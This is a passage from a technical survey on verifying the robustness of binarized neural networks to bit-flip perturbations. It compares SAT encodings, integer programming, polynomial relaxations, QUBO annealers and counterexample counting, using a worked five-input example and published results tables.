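If the flips come from a physical process, the radius can be chosen from the flip rate. Suppose a faulty sensor flips each of 784 pixels independently with probability 0.001. It flips more than four pixels in about 0.13% of images, so r = 4 covers the rest. There is no such calculation for an attacker, so someone has to judge how many pixels the attacker could change or how many changes would go unnoticed.

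The data also set an upper limit on the radius r. If two images with different labels are d flips apart, their neighbourhoods overlap when 2r is at least d. An input in the overlap would need both labels, so no network can be robust at both images. The radius should therefore be less than half the smallest distance between differently labelled images.

On very coarse images, this may leave no usable radius. Singh and colleagues shrank MNIST to 5 × 5 black-and-white images and found that some identical images had different labels, so d = 0. After they removed duplicates and contradictions, only 1,380 of the original 60,000 training images remained.

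The same radius also covers a different share of the image at different image sizes. Zhang and colleagues note that their 784-input network is more robust than their 100-input networks, and link this to its higher accuracy. For eight of the ten test images, it had no counterexamples within six flips, and none of the 100-input networks came close to that. But six flips change only 0.8% of the pixels in a 28 × 28 image, less than the 1% that a single flip changes in a 10 × 10 image. Part of the difference in robustness may be due to each flip changing less of the larger image.

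Another approach is to search for the nearest counterexample instead of fixing the radius. Singh and colleagues minimise the number of flips. Kim and Luedtke suggest a binary search, which tests a middle radius and discards half of the remaining range. This works because a counterexample within one radius is also within every larger one.

The *share* of counterexamples can fall as the radius grows, so a network can meet a limit on the share at one radius and exceed it at a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues' procedure for finding the maximal safe distance moves one step at a time from a starting radius, down if the share is too high and up if it is acceptable, so its answer can depend on where it starts. With a limit of 10% in the five-input example, starting at r = 0 or r = 1 gives a maximal safe distance of 0, because the share at r = 1 is 16.7%. Starting at r = 2 or above gives 2. Zhang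 and colleagues started from r = 3 in their experiments, so where they report a maximal safe distance for a 3% limit, the share could still be too high at a smaller radius.

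## How does a SAT solver decide whether any nearby input changes the class?

A SAT solver works on the robustness formula, which combines the neurons' constraints, the neighbourhood and the condition that the class differs. For the five-input example, with u = (1,1,1,0,0), radius 1 and expected class 1, the formula consists of these lines:

¬x1 + ¬x2 + ¬x3 + x4 + x5 ≤ 1

h1 ↔ (x1 + x2 + x3 + ¬x4 + ¬x5 ≥ 3)

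h2 ↔ (x1 + x2 + ¬x3 + x4 + ¬x5 ≥ 3)

h3 ↔ (¬x1 + x2 + x3 + ¬x4 + x5 ≥ 3)

o ↔ (h1 + h2 + h3 ≥ 2)

¬o

The top line allows at most one flip. The sign ↔ means "if and only if", so h1, h2 and h3 take the values of the hidden neurons. The variable o is true when the network outputs class 1, and the bottom line requires it to be false.

Networks with more than two classes need a longer class condition. Narodytska and colleagues point out that the solver only has to check whether some other class beats the expected one, not rank all the classes. A ten-class digit recogniser therefore needs nine comparisons joined by "or", instead of 90 for a full ranking. The condition also depends on how the network breaks ties. If the first tied class in the list wins, as in the networks of Zhang and colleagues, a class listed before the expected one only has to equal its score. Jia and Rinard require a strictly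 higher score in every case, so on such a network their version could miss a counterexample in which an earlier class has the same score.

### A run on the example

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses the value of one variable and works out which other values follow, a step called propagation. If two of those values contradict each other, the solver traces the contradiction back to the guesses that caused it, adds a clause forbidding that combination, and undoes the guesses.

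Suppose the solver first sets x1 = 0, which flips the first bit of u. The neighbourhood allows only one flip, so the other four bits keep their values. Then h1 and h3 have four true literals each, so both fire and o is true, which contradicts ¬o. The solver adds the one-literal clause x1, because x1 must be 1 in every counterexample. Next it sets x2 = 0. Now h1 has four true literals, but h2 and h3 have only two each, so o is false and every line of the formula holds. The formula is satisfiable, and the solver returns the counterexample (1,0,1,0,0).

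The solver can also confirm that the network is robust at radius 1 around the neighbouring input (1,1,1,0,1). Each of the guesses x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 makes h1 and h3 fire, so the solver adds the clauses x1, x2 and x3. Those three bits make h1 fire, so h2 and h3 must both stay off to keep o false. Since x1 and x2 already give h2 two true literals, x4 must be 0 to keep h2 off. But x2 and x3 also give h3 two true literals, so ¬x4 must be false to keep h3 off, which requires x4 to be 1. These requirements conflict and the solver has no guess left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the network is robust around this input.

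That last contradiction ruled out three inputs at once: (1,1,1,0,1) itself and the inputs with x4 or x5 flipped. On a larger network, one contradiction can rule out an enormous number of inputs, which is how a solver can be faster than checking every input individually.

### Finding the nearest counterexample

Running the query at several radii gives the distance to the nearest counterexample. Shi and colleagues suggest trying the radii in turn or using a binary search, which needs about ten queries for 784 input bits. Counterexamples can shorten the search. If a query at radius 100 returns one at distance 37, the search can continue below 37.

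In the example, the smallest distance is from 1 to 5, and a query at radius 2 can only return the input with x2 flipped. That input is at distance 1, so the search ends after one query. In general, proving that d is the smallest distance requires an unsatisfiable query at radius d − 1 as well as a counterexample at distance d.

### Turning the constraints into clauses

Narodytska and colleagues used Glucose, a standard SAT solver that accepts only clauses. They translated each cardinality constraint with a sequential counter, which adds a variable c(i, j) meaning "at least j of the first i literals are true". The variables follow a simple rule:

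c(i, j) ↔ (li ∧ c(i−1, j−1)) ∨ c(i−1, j)

At least j of the first i literals are true if at least j of the first i − 1 are true, or if at least j − 1 of those are true and literal i is also true. Each rule becomes four clauses (three when j = 1). For a neuron with n inputs and threshold k, c(n, k) is the neuron's output.

The counter for h1 needs 5 × 3 = 15 extra variables, and the counter and its link to h1 together need 50 clauses. At radius 1, the whole six-line example formula above becomes 202 clauses over 70 variables. A counter's size depends heavily on its threshold. The same neighbourhood takes 10 extra variables and 32 clauses when encoded as fewer than two flips, but 20 extra variables and 66 clauses when encoded as at least four agreements.

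A neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392 would need about 307,000 extra variables, and a layer of 500 such neurons would need about 154 million. Jia and Rinard also tried a more compact translation, called cardinality networks, but it was not consistently faster on their networks, which had low thresholds.

The formulas in the 2018 experiments averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, for a network with hidden layers of only 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons. A Hamming limit would probably have made the formulas larger because it allows any input bit to flip, whereas the brightness limit in those experiments let the encoder treat most input bits as constants.

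### Solving the formula in two halves

Narodytska and colleagues speed up the search by splitting the formula after the first block of neurons. The generator contains the neighbourhood and the first block, while the verifier contains the remaining blocks and the class condition. A solver finds an input that satisfies the generator and tests whether its first-block outputs can lead to a wrong class. If they can't, the solver identifies which of those outputs were enough to rule out a wrong class, and the generator then excludes every input that produces them.

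In the example, suppose the generator first proposes u, with h1, h2 and h3 active. Two active neurons are enough for class 1, so the solver can attribute the failure to h1 and h2 and add the clause ¬h1 ∨ ¬h2. This removes u and the inputs with x3 or x4 flipped. If the generator next proposes the input with x1 flipped, the clause ¬h1 ∨ ¬h3 removes it and the input with x5 flipped. The only remaining input, with x2 flipped, is the counterexample.

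The experiments used ordinary MNIST images, rotated digits, and digits with part of a photograph as background. From each set, the researchers picked 200 test images that the network classified correctly, and they allowed 300 seconds per image. They compared the plain SAT query, the two-part search, and integer linear programming (ILP), which works with inequalities over whole numbers. The table shows how many images each method decided, by finding a counterexample or proving that none exists.

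| Images | Brightness limit (grey levels) | ILP | Plain SAT | Two-part search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 130 | 180 | 171 |
| MNIST | 5 | 165 | 191 | 188 |
| Rotated digits | 1 | 125 | 179 | 197 |
| Rotated digits | 5 | 170 | 196 | 198 |
| Photograph background | 1 | 143 | 191 | 191 |
| Photograph background | 5 | 70 | 104 | 116 |

Both SAT methods clearly beat ILP, but neither was always better than the other. On MNIST at a limit of 1, the two-part search averaged 34 seconds and the plain query averaged 77 seconds. These averages cover only the images each method decided, and the two-part search decided nine fewer images, so its advantage may be smaller than it looks.

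A larger limit made the ordinary and rotated digits easier to decide, probably because counterexamples were easy to find, but it made the digits with photograph backgrounds harder to decide. At a limit of 5, the two-part search found counterexamples for 112 of the 200 images and left 84 undecided.

### Propagation without clauses

An ordinary SAT solver needs the counter variables only because it can't store a cardinality constraint directly. Jia and Rinard extended MiniSat, a small, well-known solver, to store these constraints directly, and called the result MiniSatCS. Yang and colleagues use the same approach in their 2025 solver, which also produces proofs of its "robust" verdicts.

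For a neuron with the constraint y ↔ (l1 + … + ln ≥ k), propagation needs four rules.

| What the solver knows | What follows |
|---|---|
| At least k literals are true | y is true |
| At least n − k + 1 literals are false | y is false |
| y is true and n − k literals are false | All the other literals are true |
| y is false and k − 1 literals are true | All the other literals are false |

To apply the rules, the solver of Yang and colleagues tracks how many literals in each constraint are true and how many are unassigned, updating both counts as it assigns variables. They illustrate the rules with the constraint x4 ↔ (x1 + ¬x2 + x3 ≥ 2), where k = 2. Suppose x4 is false and the solver guesses x3 = 1. Now k − 1 literals are true, so the other two must be false, which gives x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. If the formula also contains the clause x1 ∨ ¬x2, these values contradict it, so x3 must be 0.

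Clause learning still needs a clause as the reason for each inferred value, but the solver can write these clauses when it needs them. Here, with x4 false, the reasons are ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 and x2 ∨ ¬x3.

On a large MNIST network that Jia and Rinard had trained to be easy to verify, MiniSatCS took 0.66 seconds per image on average. Ordinary MiniSat with sequential counters took 226 seconds, and RoundingSat, a solver for pseudo-Boolean constraints, took 34 seconds. Jia and Rinard also changed how MiniSat chooses the values it guesses, so direct propagation may not explain the whole speedup over MiniSat.

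*In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes another weakness, which direct propagation does not fix. In one of its examples, a neuron fires if at least two of ¬a, ¬b and c are true, and a is already set to 1. If the neuron were also set to fire, the solver could infer b = 0 and c = 1. Without that information, it can infer nothing. Almost every constraint in a BNN has this form, so the solver may make many guesses before it reaches a contradiction.

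The neuron constraints alone can't contradict each other, because every input gives some output. Contradictions arise only when the neighbourhood constraint on the input and the class condition on the output are added. The 2020 paper therefore suggests guiding the search through the layers from one end of the network to the other, although no solver at the time had been built to do this.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

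Changing the network can help more than changing the solver. Narodytska and colleagues (2020) set near-zero weights to exactly 0 during training, which removes those connections and shortens the constraints. This reduced an MNIST network from 623,000 weights to 32,000, while accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 96.4%. Accuracy rose on pictures of clothing and on digits with photograph backgrounds. The resulting MNIST formulas averaged 63,000 variables and 224,000 clauses. Without this change, the encoding program usually ran out of its 10 GB of memory.

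They also trained neurons to be stable, meaning that each neuron's output stays the same throughout the region, as h1's does in the example. The encoder finds stable neurons by calculating, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each neuron's sum can reach. It then replaces the stable neurons with constants.

A Hamming limit makes this calculation simple for the first layer. If m of a neuron's literals are true at u, then between m − r and m + r are true anywhere in R(u, r). The neuron always fires if m − r is at least k, and never fires if m + r is less than k. The limit can therefore fix many first-layer neurons even though it fixes no input bits. In the example at radius 1, however, h2 and h3 are not stable, because they need three true literals and can have two to four.

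Training for stability made about 40% of the neurons stable on average and the solver three to six times faster. But stable neurons don't guarantee a robust network. For one kind of MNIST network, at a limit of five grey levels, the solver found counterexamples for 13 of 100 images without this training and 43 of 100 with it.

Jia and Rinard found that setting small weights to zero spreads the zeros unevenly between the layers of convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole image. In one MNIST network, 81% of the weights were zero, but only 16% of those in the first layer were. Their method, BinMask, trains a separate on/off switch for every weight, and it produced a network with 84% zeros overall and at least 83% in every layer. The two networks were about equally accurate, but the average solving time over 40 images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds with BinMask.

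With BinMask, 65% of the images still reached the one-hour limit on a larger network. Jia and Rinard then added a training penalty for thresholds above 5. A low threshold gives a smaller formula when the solver uses clauses. It also helps when the solver propagates directly, because a few known literals are enough to determine the neuron's output. The average threshold fell from 148 to 2.7, and the average solving time fell from more than 40 minutes to 0.005 seconds.

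The penalty reduced accuracy slightly on MNIST, from 98.9% to 96.3%, but substantially on CIFAR-10, from 53.9% to 35.2%.

### Speed compared with real-valued networks

Jia and Rinard compared their BNNs with published results by Xiao and colleagues for ordinary networks of the same architecture. Both groups measured verifiable accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The table gives their results for the smaller of two architectures. The limits are on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the times include building the formula.

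| Dataset | Limit per pixel | BNN: time per image | Real-valued: time per image | BNN: verifiable accuracy | Real-valued: verifiable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.016 s | 5.5 s | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.015 s | 7.1 s | 66.4% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.027 s | 66 s | 26.1% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.033 s | 61 s | 18.9% | 20.3% |

Across both architectures, verifying the BNNs was between 338 and 2,441 times faster. Building the formula took almost all of the remaining time. For the small MNIST network at a limit of 0.1, the solver took only 0.0004 seconds.

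Jia and Rinard describe the verifiable accuracy as comparable in most cases, but the small BNNs trail the real-valued networks by 14 points in one row and 20 in another. The larger BNNs did better, with 77.6% on MNIST at 0.3 and 22.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Both figures are higher than those for the larger real-valued networks, but the verifier for those networks timed out on 24.1% and 5.4% of the images, which count as unverified.

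The fast solver also showed that testing with attacks can miss many counterexamples. One CIFAR-10 network still classified 22.8% of the test images correctly after a standard gradient-based attack, which changes the input step by step in the direction that seems most likely to cause an error. The solver proved robustness for only 11.1% of the test images, so the attack had missed counterexamples for about half of the images that survived it. Jia and Rinard raised the proven share to 22.6% by adjusting the gradients used in training and the attack, and adding counterexamples from the solver to the training data.

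The class condition can also cover more than one network. Jia and Rinard paired two MNIST networks and rejected any input on which the networks disagreed, so a counterexample must make both give the same wrong class. The solver found one for 17.2% of the test images, compared with 33.6% and 22.4% for the two networks separately, and took 0.003 seconds per image.

### Why these times don't carry over to bit flips

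All of these headline results limit how far each pixel's brightness can move, not how many bits can flip. The difference matters a great deal for these networks. The convolutional MNIST networks round each pixel's brightness to a multiple of 0.61, so a black pixel that brightens by 0.3, the largest change in the tests, still rounds to 0. Most of an MNIST image is black background, so most of the rounded input can't change, but all the white pixels in the digit can drop by one level at the same time.

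In a Hamming neighbourhood, by contrast, any background pixel can flip, but only r pixels can change at once. Encoding this limit for MiniSatCS would take just one more cardinality constraint, and Yang and colleagues already define robustness by Hamming distance. But a solving time of a few milliseconds under a brightness limit doesn't predict the solving time for R(u, 4), even on the same network.

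### How hard is the question in the worst case?

Shi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a Boolean function keeps its value within a given distance of an input is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a nearby input that changes the function's value, and the computer checks it by running the function on that input. Nobody knows of a type of proof for "yes" that is always short, or of a method that solves coNP-complete problems quickly in every case.

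Their argument starts from another coNP-complete problem. Take a formula f in n variables, made of "and" terms joined by "or", and ask whether it is true for every assignment. Add a new variable t, define g = f ∨ t, and choose any starting input with t = 0. Then g keeps its value within n flips exactly when f is always true:

- If f is always true, g is too, so no number of flips changes its value.
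- If f is false at the starting input, flipping t changes g from 0 to 1.
- If f is true at the starting input but false at some other assignment, moving to that assignment takes at most n flips and changes g from 1 to 0.

Without t, a formula that is never true would also keep its value everywhere, so the answer would be wrong. The published proof doesn't give a starting value for t, but it has to be 0, because reaching a false assignment could take n + 1 flips if t started at 1.

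This theorem covers Boolean functions in general. A construction by Goyal and Dutta, which turns a list of clauses into a BNN, shows that the problem is no easier for BNNs when the radius is part of the question. If their network outputs +1 on an input u, then u satisfies the clauses. If it outputs −1, the clauses are satisfiable exactly when some input within n flips of u has the other class, because that neighbourhood contains every input. A fast method for the robustness question would therefore solve every SAT problem quickly. Their neurons connect to only some of the neurons in the previous layer, so the argument applies to BNNs that allow a weight of 0. It doesn't directly cover networks in which every weight has to be +1 or −1.

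The hardness proof also does not show that verification is hard for a small fixed radius, because checking every input within that radius takes polynomial time. The proof uses networks built to encode difficult formulas, but Jia and Rinard's penalty on thresholds shows that training can greatly affect the difficulty in practice.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) gives a hardness proof for ordinary layered networks in which the difficulty comes from the distance limit. The proof uses vertex covers. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line. Each point gets a bit, each line gets a clause requiring at least one of its ends, and the starting input has no points chosen. Choosing all the points satisfies every clause, so finding some counterexample is trivial, but deciding whether k flips are enough is NP-complete.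 "Or" neurons like those of Goyal and Dutta can express the same clauses, so this proof also applies to BNNs that allow a weight of 0.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that even approximating the size of the smallest adversarial change to within a guaranteed factor is hard for ReLU networks. The proof builds on set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain all of n items. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a cover much smaller than ln n times the minimum size. A BNN can also represent this problem, with one "or" neuron for each item and an "and" neuron to combine them. If the starting input chooses no sets, the distance to the nearest counterexample equals the number of sets in the smallest cover.

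## Can optimisation methods or special hardware answer the same question?

A SAT solver returns yes or no, while an optimisation method computes the smallest margin in the neighbourhood R(u, r). The margin of an input is the score of the expected class minus the highest score among the other classes. If the smallest margin is positive, the network is robust in R(u, r). If it is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample. If it is zero, the expected class ties with another class, and the verdict depends on how the network breaks ties.

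In the five-input example, the margin is 6 when all three hidden neurons are active, 2 when two are, −2 when one is and −6 when none is. The margin at u = (1,1,1,0,0) is 6, but flipping x2 lowers it to −2, the minimum over R(u, 1).

A solver rarely needs the exact minimum margin. One input in the neighbourhood with a negative margin shows that the network is not robust there, and a proof that the margin can't fall below some positive number shows that it is. If a search finds only positive margins and provides no such proof, the question is still open, however long the search ran.

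### Neurons as linear inequalities

Integer programming minimises a linear expression over whole-number variables that must satisfy linear inequalities. Suppose a neuron has n literals and threshold k, m of its literals are true, and its output is h. Two inequalities describe it:

m ≥ k·h

m ≤ (k − 1) + (n − k + 1)·h

If h = 1, the upper line requires at least k true literals, and the lower line only requires m ≤ n, which always holds. If h = 0, the lower line requires m < k, and the upper line has no effect. These inequalities, which a large enough constant can switch off, are called big-M constraints.

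Solvers begin with a relaxation, in which the 0/1 variables can take any value from 0 to 1. The relaxed problem is much easier to solve, and its minimum is never above the original minimum because every solution to the original problem is still allowed. A positive relaxed minimum therefore proves robustness. But the relaxation makes the big-M constraints very weak. A hidden neuron in the example must output 1 when three of its literals are true, but the relaxation only requires h ≥ 1/3.

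Suppose x2 can't flip, and at most one of the other four bits of u can. Each of those flips turns off exactly one neuron, so the true minimum margin is 2 and the network is robust. The relaxed minimum is −2/3, which doesn't settle whether the network is robust. The solver then has to branch by picking a neuron and solving the problem once with its output set to 0 and once with it set to 1. It continues until it finds a counterexample or rules out every branch. This always gives an answer eventually, but the number of branches can double with every neuron.

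*A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (Lazarus and Kochenderfer, 2022) uses an early version of this formulation. Instead of minimising the margin, the solver searches for any input with a wrong output. Such an input is a counterexample, and a complete search that finds none proves that none exists. The paper's inequalities allow either output when a neuron's sum is exactly zero, so the solver could return a counterexample that the real network classifies correctly. The whole-number threshold k avoids this problem.

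On MNIST, with each pixel's brightness allowed to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a query took 0.22 seconds on average for the BNN and 5.5 seconds for an ordinary network. The solver proved 88.2% of the images robust for the BNN and 94.3% for the ordinary network. For one safety property of the ACAS Xu aircraft system, verification took 41 seconds on the ordinary network, which satisfied the property. It took 2.4 seconds on a BNN with full-precision inputs, which violated the property, and 5.7 seconds on a BNN with 8-bit inputs, which satisfied it.

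### Tightening the integer program

Kim and Luedtke extended a similar 2021 formulation by Shaoning Han and Andrés Gómez. The highest score among the rivals isn't a linear expression, so earlier work solved a separate problem for each rival, nine for a digit recogniser. Kim and Luedtke add a 0/1 variable for each rival and require exactly one of them to be 1, so the solver chooses the rival and the input together. The objective then contains products of these variables with neuron outputs, and they replace each product with a new variable constrained by linear inequalities. For a digit recogniser with 100 neurons in the last hidden layer, this adds 900 variables.

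They also tighten the relaxation by working forwards through the layers. They first find the neurons that are stable within the neighbourhood and fix their outputs. They then check pairs of neurons for combinations of outputs that can't occur. Each check is a small integer program that involves one layer and no big-M constraints.

Both steps help in the example with x2 held fixed. h1 is stable, and fixing its output at 1 raises the relaxed minimum from −2/3 to 2/3, which is already enough to prove robustness. No allowed flip turns off both h2 and h3, so h2 + h3 ≥ 1. Adding this constraint raises the relaxed minimum to 2, the true value. In their experiments, Kim and Luedtke looked for such pairs only from the second hidden layer onwards, because with 784 inputs and few changes, one altered image can usually push two first-layer sums to their extremes at the same time.

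They trained nine MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers and error rates from 2.3% to 7.5%. For each network, they ran a six-step search on ten test images to find the largest radius they could prove safe, allowing an hour per attempt. They measured L1 distance on grey images, where changing a pixel from black to white counts as 1. A proof at radius 5.28 therefore covers changes of any size to any five pixels, which is much closer to a Hamming guarantee than the brightness limits in most SAT experiments. The table gives the average radius for four of the networks.

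| Neurons per hidden layer | One problem per rival | Single problem | Single problem, neurons fixed | Single problem, neurons fixed and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 |
| 300, 200 | 1.60 | 5.45 | 6.28 | 6.28 |
| 300, 200, 100 | 2.95 | 4.30 | 4.43 | 5.45 |
| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 0.64 | 2.17 | 2.34 | 3.88 |

These radii show what the solver could prove in the time allowed, so the low figures for the largest network don't mean it is less robust. Over 445 queries, fixing neurons and adding pairs raised the number solved from 376 to 431 and cut the typical number of branches from about 9,200 to seven. With Han and Gómez's inequalities, which describe each neuron on its own as tightly as possible, the solver finished only 370 queries. This suggests that much of the looseness comes from how neurons combine.

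This is hard to compare with SAT solving because Kim and Luedtke tested only integer programs, while Jia and Rinard got their millisecond times on sparse networks trained to be easy to verify, and used a different distance measure.

### Lower bounds from polynomials

A relaxation can also be nonlinear. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons with quadratic constraints. For a neuron with sum s and output a, the constraints are a² = 1 and a·s ≥ 0. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who built the SAT solver in the previous section.)

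The relaxation treats each product of two variables as a new variable, but requires every squared expression to stay non-negative. This is a semidefinite program, which solvers can handle efficiently at moderate sizes. Its solution expresses the margin minus some number λ as a sum of squares plus non-negative multiples of the constraints, which proves that the margin is at least λ. For example, 1 − a can't be negative when a² = 1, because it then equals (1 − a)²/2.

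The simplest version of this relaxation can be looser than the linear one. Yang and colleagues therefore add constraints that hold automatically for ±1 values but not for relaxed ones. For example, with ±1 weights and n inputs from the previous layer, neither 1 + a nor n minus the weighted sum can be negative, so their product can't be either. They prove that these constraints make the bound at least as tight as the linear one.

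The experiments used the first 100 MNIST test images and networks with two hidden layers of 500 neurons. The table shows how many images each method proved robust on the sparser network, with a ten-minute limit for the integer program.

| Brightness limit (grey levels) | Linear relaxation | Polynomial relaxation | Integer program | Average time, polynomial | Average time, integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
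| 0.25 | 83 | 91 | 95 | 3.6 s | 0.04 s |
| 0.5 | 31 | 60 | 94 | 6.7 s | 1.2 s |
| 1 | 1 | 21 | 50 | 11 s | 252 s |
| 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 38 s | 428 s |

The integer program proved more images robust in every row and found between 3 and 20 counterexamples, which the relaxations aren't designed to find. But it slowed down much more than they did as the limit grew. When the limit was on straight-line (L2) distance, the polynomial method did better on the harder settings. At the middle limit for the same network, it proved 36 images robust and averaged 20 seconds per image, while the exact solver proved 30 and averaged 447 seconds.

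All of these brightness limits are tiny, and none of the tests used bit flips. The method could easily handle a Hamming neighbourhood, which needs only the constraint x² = 1 for each input and one linear inequality for the radius, but it is unknown how tight the bounds would be.

### Turning constraints into penalties

Ising machines search for low values of a quadratic expression in many bits, with no separate constraints. This kind of problem is called a QUBO (quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation). Singh and colleagues convert the robustness question into a QUBO. They write the changed input as x XOR τ, where the variables τ1 to τn indicate which input bits are flipped. The expression to minimise is the number of flips plus a penalty for every broken constraint.

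A neuron's penalty uses the number of true literals written in binary. If the neuron has 3, 7, 15 or any other 2ᴺ − 1 inputs, the leading bit of that number is 1 exactly when more than half of them are true. The output o of the five-input example works this way, since it is 1 when at least two hidden neurons are active. With a spare bit a, the constraint is

2o + a = h1 + h2 + h3

and the penalty is (h1 + h2 + h3 − 2o − a)², which is zero only when the constraint holds. To get suitable input sizes, Singh and colleagues pad their images with zeros, so 784 pixels become 1,023 inputs.

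The penalties need enough weight to stop a false solution from having the lowest value. Singh and colleagues give each one a weight of 1 and report that this worked in their tests, but it can fail even in the small example. For the input (1,1,1,0,1), the nearest counterexample is two flips away. If two flips are allowed, a genuine counterexample has a value of 2. Leaving the input unchanged and falsely setting o to 0 breaks one constraint by 1, so this false solution has a value of only 1. A weight larger than the flip limit prevents this. The published penalty for "not" also has a misprint. It lacks a constant +1, and squaring it as printed would penalise the correct values.

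The tests used ten-class networks with a single hidden layer of seven neurons and accuracies between 41% and 66%.

| Image size | Variables in the QUBO | Gurobi: broken constraints | Simulated annealing: broken constraints | Free energy machine: broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 276 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 × 7 | 413 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 × 11 | 676 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 28 × 28 | 2,235 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

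Gurobi is a commercial exact solver, and the researchers stopped it early when it no longer made progress. The other two methods are heuristics that make random changes and gradually settle on a solution, and both ran on ordinary computers. The researchers confirmed each of the free energy machine's solutions by running the network on the changed image.

They also tried special hardware on a problem with 113 variables, built from a two-class network with three hidden layers of three neurons and a limit of 15 flips. Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, a conventional chip designed for such problems, satisfied all 1,273 constraints in 0.37 seconds. Simulated annealing took 3.6 seconds and Gurobi 61 seconds. D-Wave's quantum annealer took 0.72 seconds for 5,000 samples, but its best sample satisfied only 356 constraints. Each of its qubits connects to only a few others, while these problems link almost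 every variable to every other.

The Digital Annealer's 168-fold advantage over Gurobi applies to the QUBO form, which suits annealers. Kim and Luedtke used Gurobi on networks with hundreds of neurons per layer, with the problem written in a form that suits Gurobi much better.

### Using imperfect solutions

In *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026) noticed that a solution can be useful without satisfying every constraint. They take only the flip mask from the solution, flip those bits of the input and run the network. If the class changes, the flipped input is a counterexample, whatever values the other variables had.

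The proposed chip stores the QUBO's coefficients in memory and does the arithmetic there, which avoids moving data to a processor. Lowering the memory's supply voltage makes some stored bits flip at random, and this noise helps the search escape poor solutions. Simulations of the design covered six problems with 183 to 1,066 variables, each built from one image and a two-class network, and drew 2,000 samples per problem.

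| Input size | Starting class | Counterexamples, proposed chip | Counterexamples, simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 0 | 994 | 526 |
| 7 × 7 | 1 | 53 | 197 |
| 11 × 11 | 0 | 106 | 291 |
| 11 × 11 | 1 | 373 | 460 |
| 28 × 28 | 0 | 438 | 1,110 |
| 28 × 28 | 1 | 1,510 | 484 |

Both methods found counterexamples every time, and simulated annealing found more in four of the six problems. The problems were probably not difficult, because the perturbation limits for the three image sizes were 16, 32 and 256 pixels, about a quarter to a third of each image. The 7 × 7 network was also right only 16% of the time, far worse than guessing between two classes. Vadlamani and colleagues don't compare the methods with flipping pixels at random, which might also have succeeded often.

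The chip would be an estimated 178 times faster than a workstation processor and use 1,538 times less power. These figures are projections from an earlier chip for route planning and assume 8-bit coefficients, whereas the counts in the table come from simulations at higher precision.

Neither Ising paper proves any input robust. Singh and colleagues conclude that their results "can correctly tell if the BNN is robust or not", but they only demonstrated cases where it was not robust. In the 7 × 7 problem with starting class 1, only 53 of the chip's 2,000 samples were counterexamples, so if samples are independent, a run of 20 would find none about 58% of the time, even though the input is not robust. More samples would reduce that chance, but another input's only counterexample could be much harder to find. With heavy enough penalties, the true minimum of the QUBO would show whether the input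 is robust, but an annealer doesn't prove that the lowest value it found is the minimum. Proving that requires a lower bound, such as those that integer programs and polynomial relaxations produce.

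## How many inputs in the neighbourhood are misclassified?

A solver stops at the first counterexample and returns "not robust", whether the neighbourhood contains one counterexample or several million. This is the usual result on the benchmark that Baluta and colleagues built for their 2019 counting tool. The benchmark has 960 robustness questions about BNNs that classify 10 × 10 digit images. Yang and colleagues, who built the solver that stores cardinality constraints directly, found that only 125 of these questions have no counterexample, so the correct result for the other 835 is "not robust".

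Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that a yes-or-no answer is too coarse for choosing between networks or improving their training. A count gives more detail, but whether that detail matters depends on what changes the input.

### Attackers and noise

The distance to the nearest counterexample matters most against an attacker, but the number of counterexamples also matters under random noise. The two measures can rank inputs in opposite orders. In the five-input example, let v = (1,1,1,0,1), which differs from u = (1,1,1,0,0) only in the last bit and also has class 1.

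| Centre | Counterexamples at one flip | Counterexamples at two flips | Share of the radius-2 neighbourhood | Error rate if each bit flips with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 6.3% | 7.4% |
| v | 0 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 43.8% | 5.4% |

An attacker limited to one flip can change the class at u but not at v. By share, v looks seven times worse.

The last column shows that the share can mislead even for noise. The share equals the probability of an error only if every input in the neighbourhood is equally likely. In that case, two flips are twice as likely as one, because there are ten ways to flip two bits and five ways to flip one. If each bit instead flips independently with probability 0.1, a single flip is more than four times as likely as two, and the lone counterexample next to u is more likely to cause an error than the seven around v combined.

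A weighted count handles this case. As *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* explains, each variable gets one weight for true and another for false. An assignment's weight is the product of the weights for its variables' values, and the counter adds up the weights of the solutions. With weights of 0.1 for a flipped bit and 0.9 for an unflipped one, the weighted count over all 32 inputs is the error rate in the table. Baluta and colleagues left weighted counting for future work, so all their figures assume a uniform distribution.

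In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) consider the objection that an attacker will always use the weakest point. Their main reply concerns randomised smoothing, a defence that runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. One nearby counterexample barely affects that vote, while a large share of counterexamples can change the result. This is a good reason to count counterexamples when the system uses smoothing, but the objection still applies to a system that runs the network once on whatever the attacker supplies.

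### Counting inputs, not assignments

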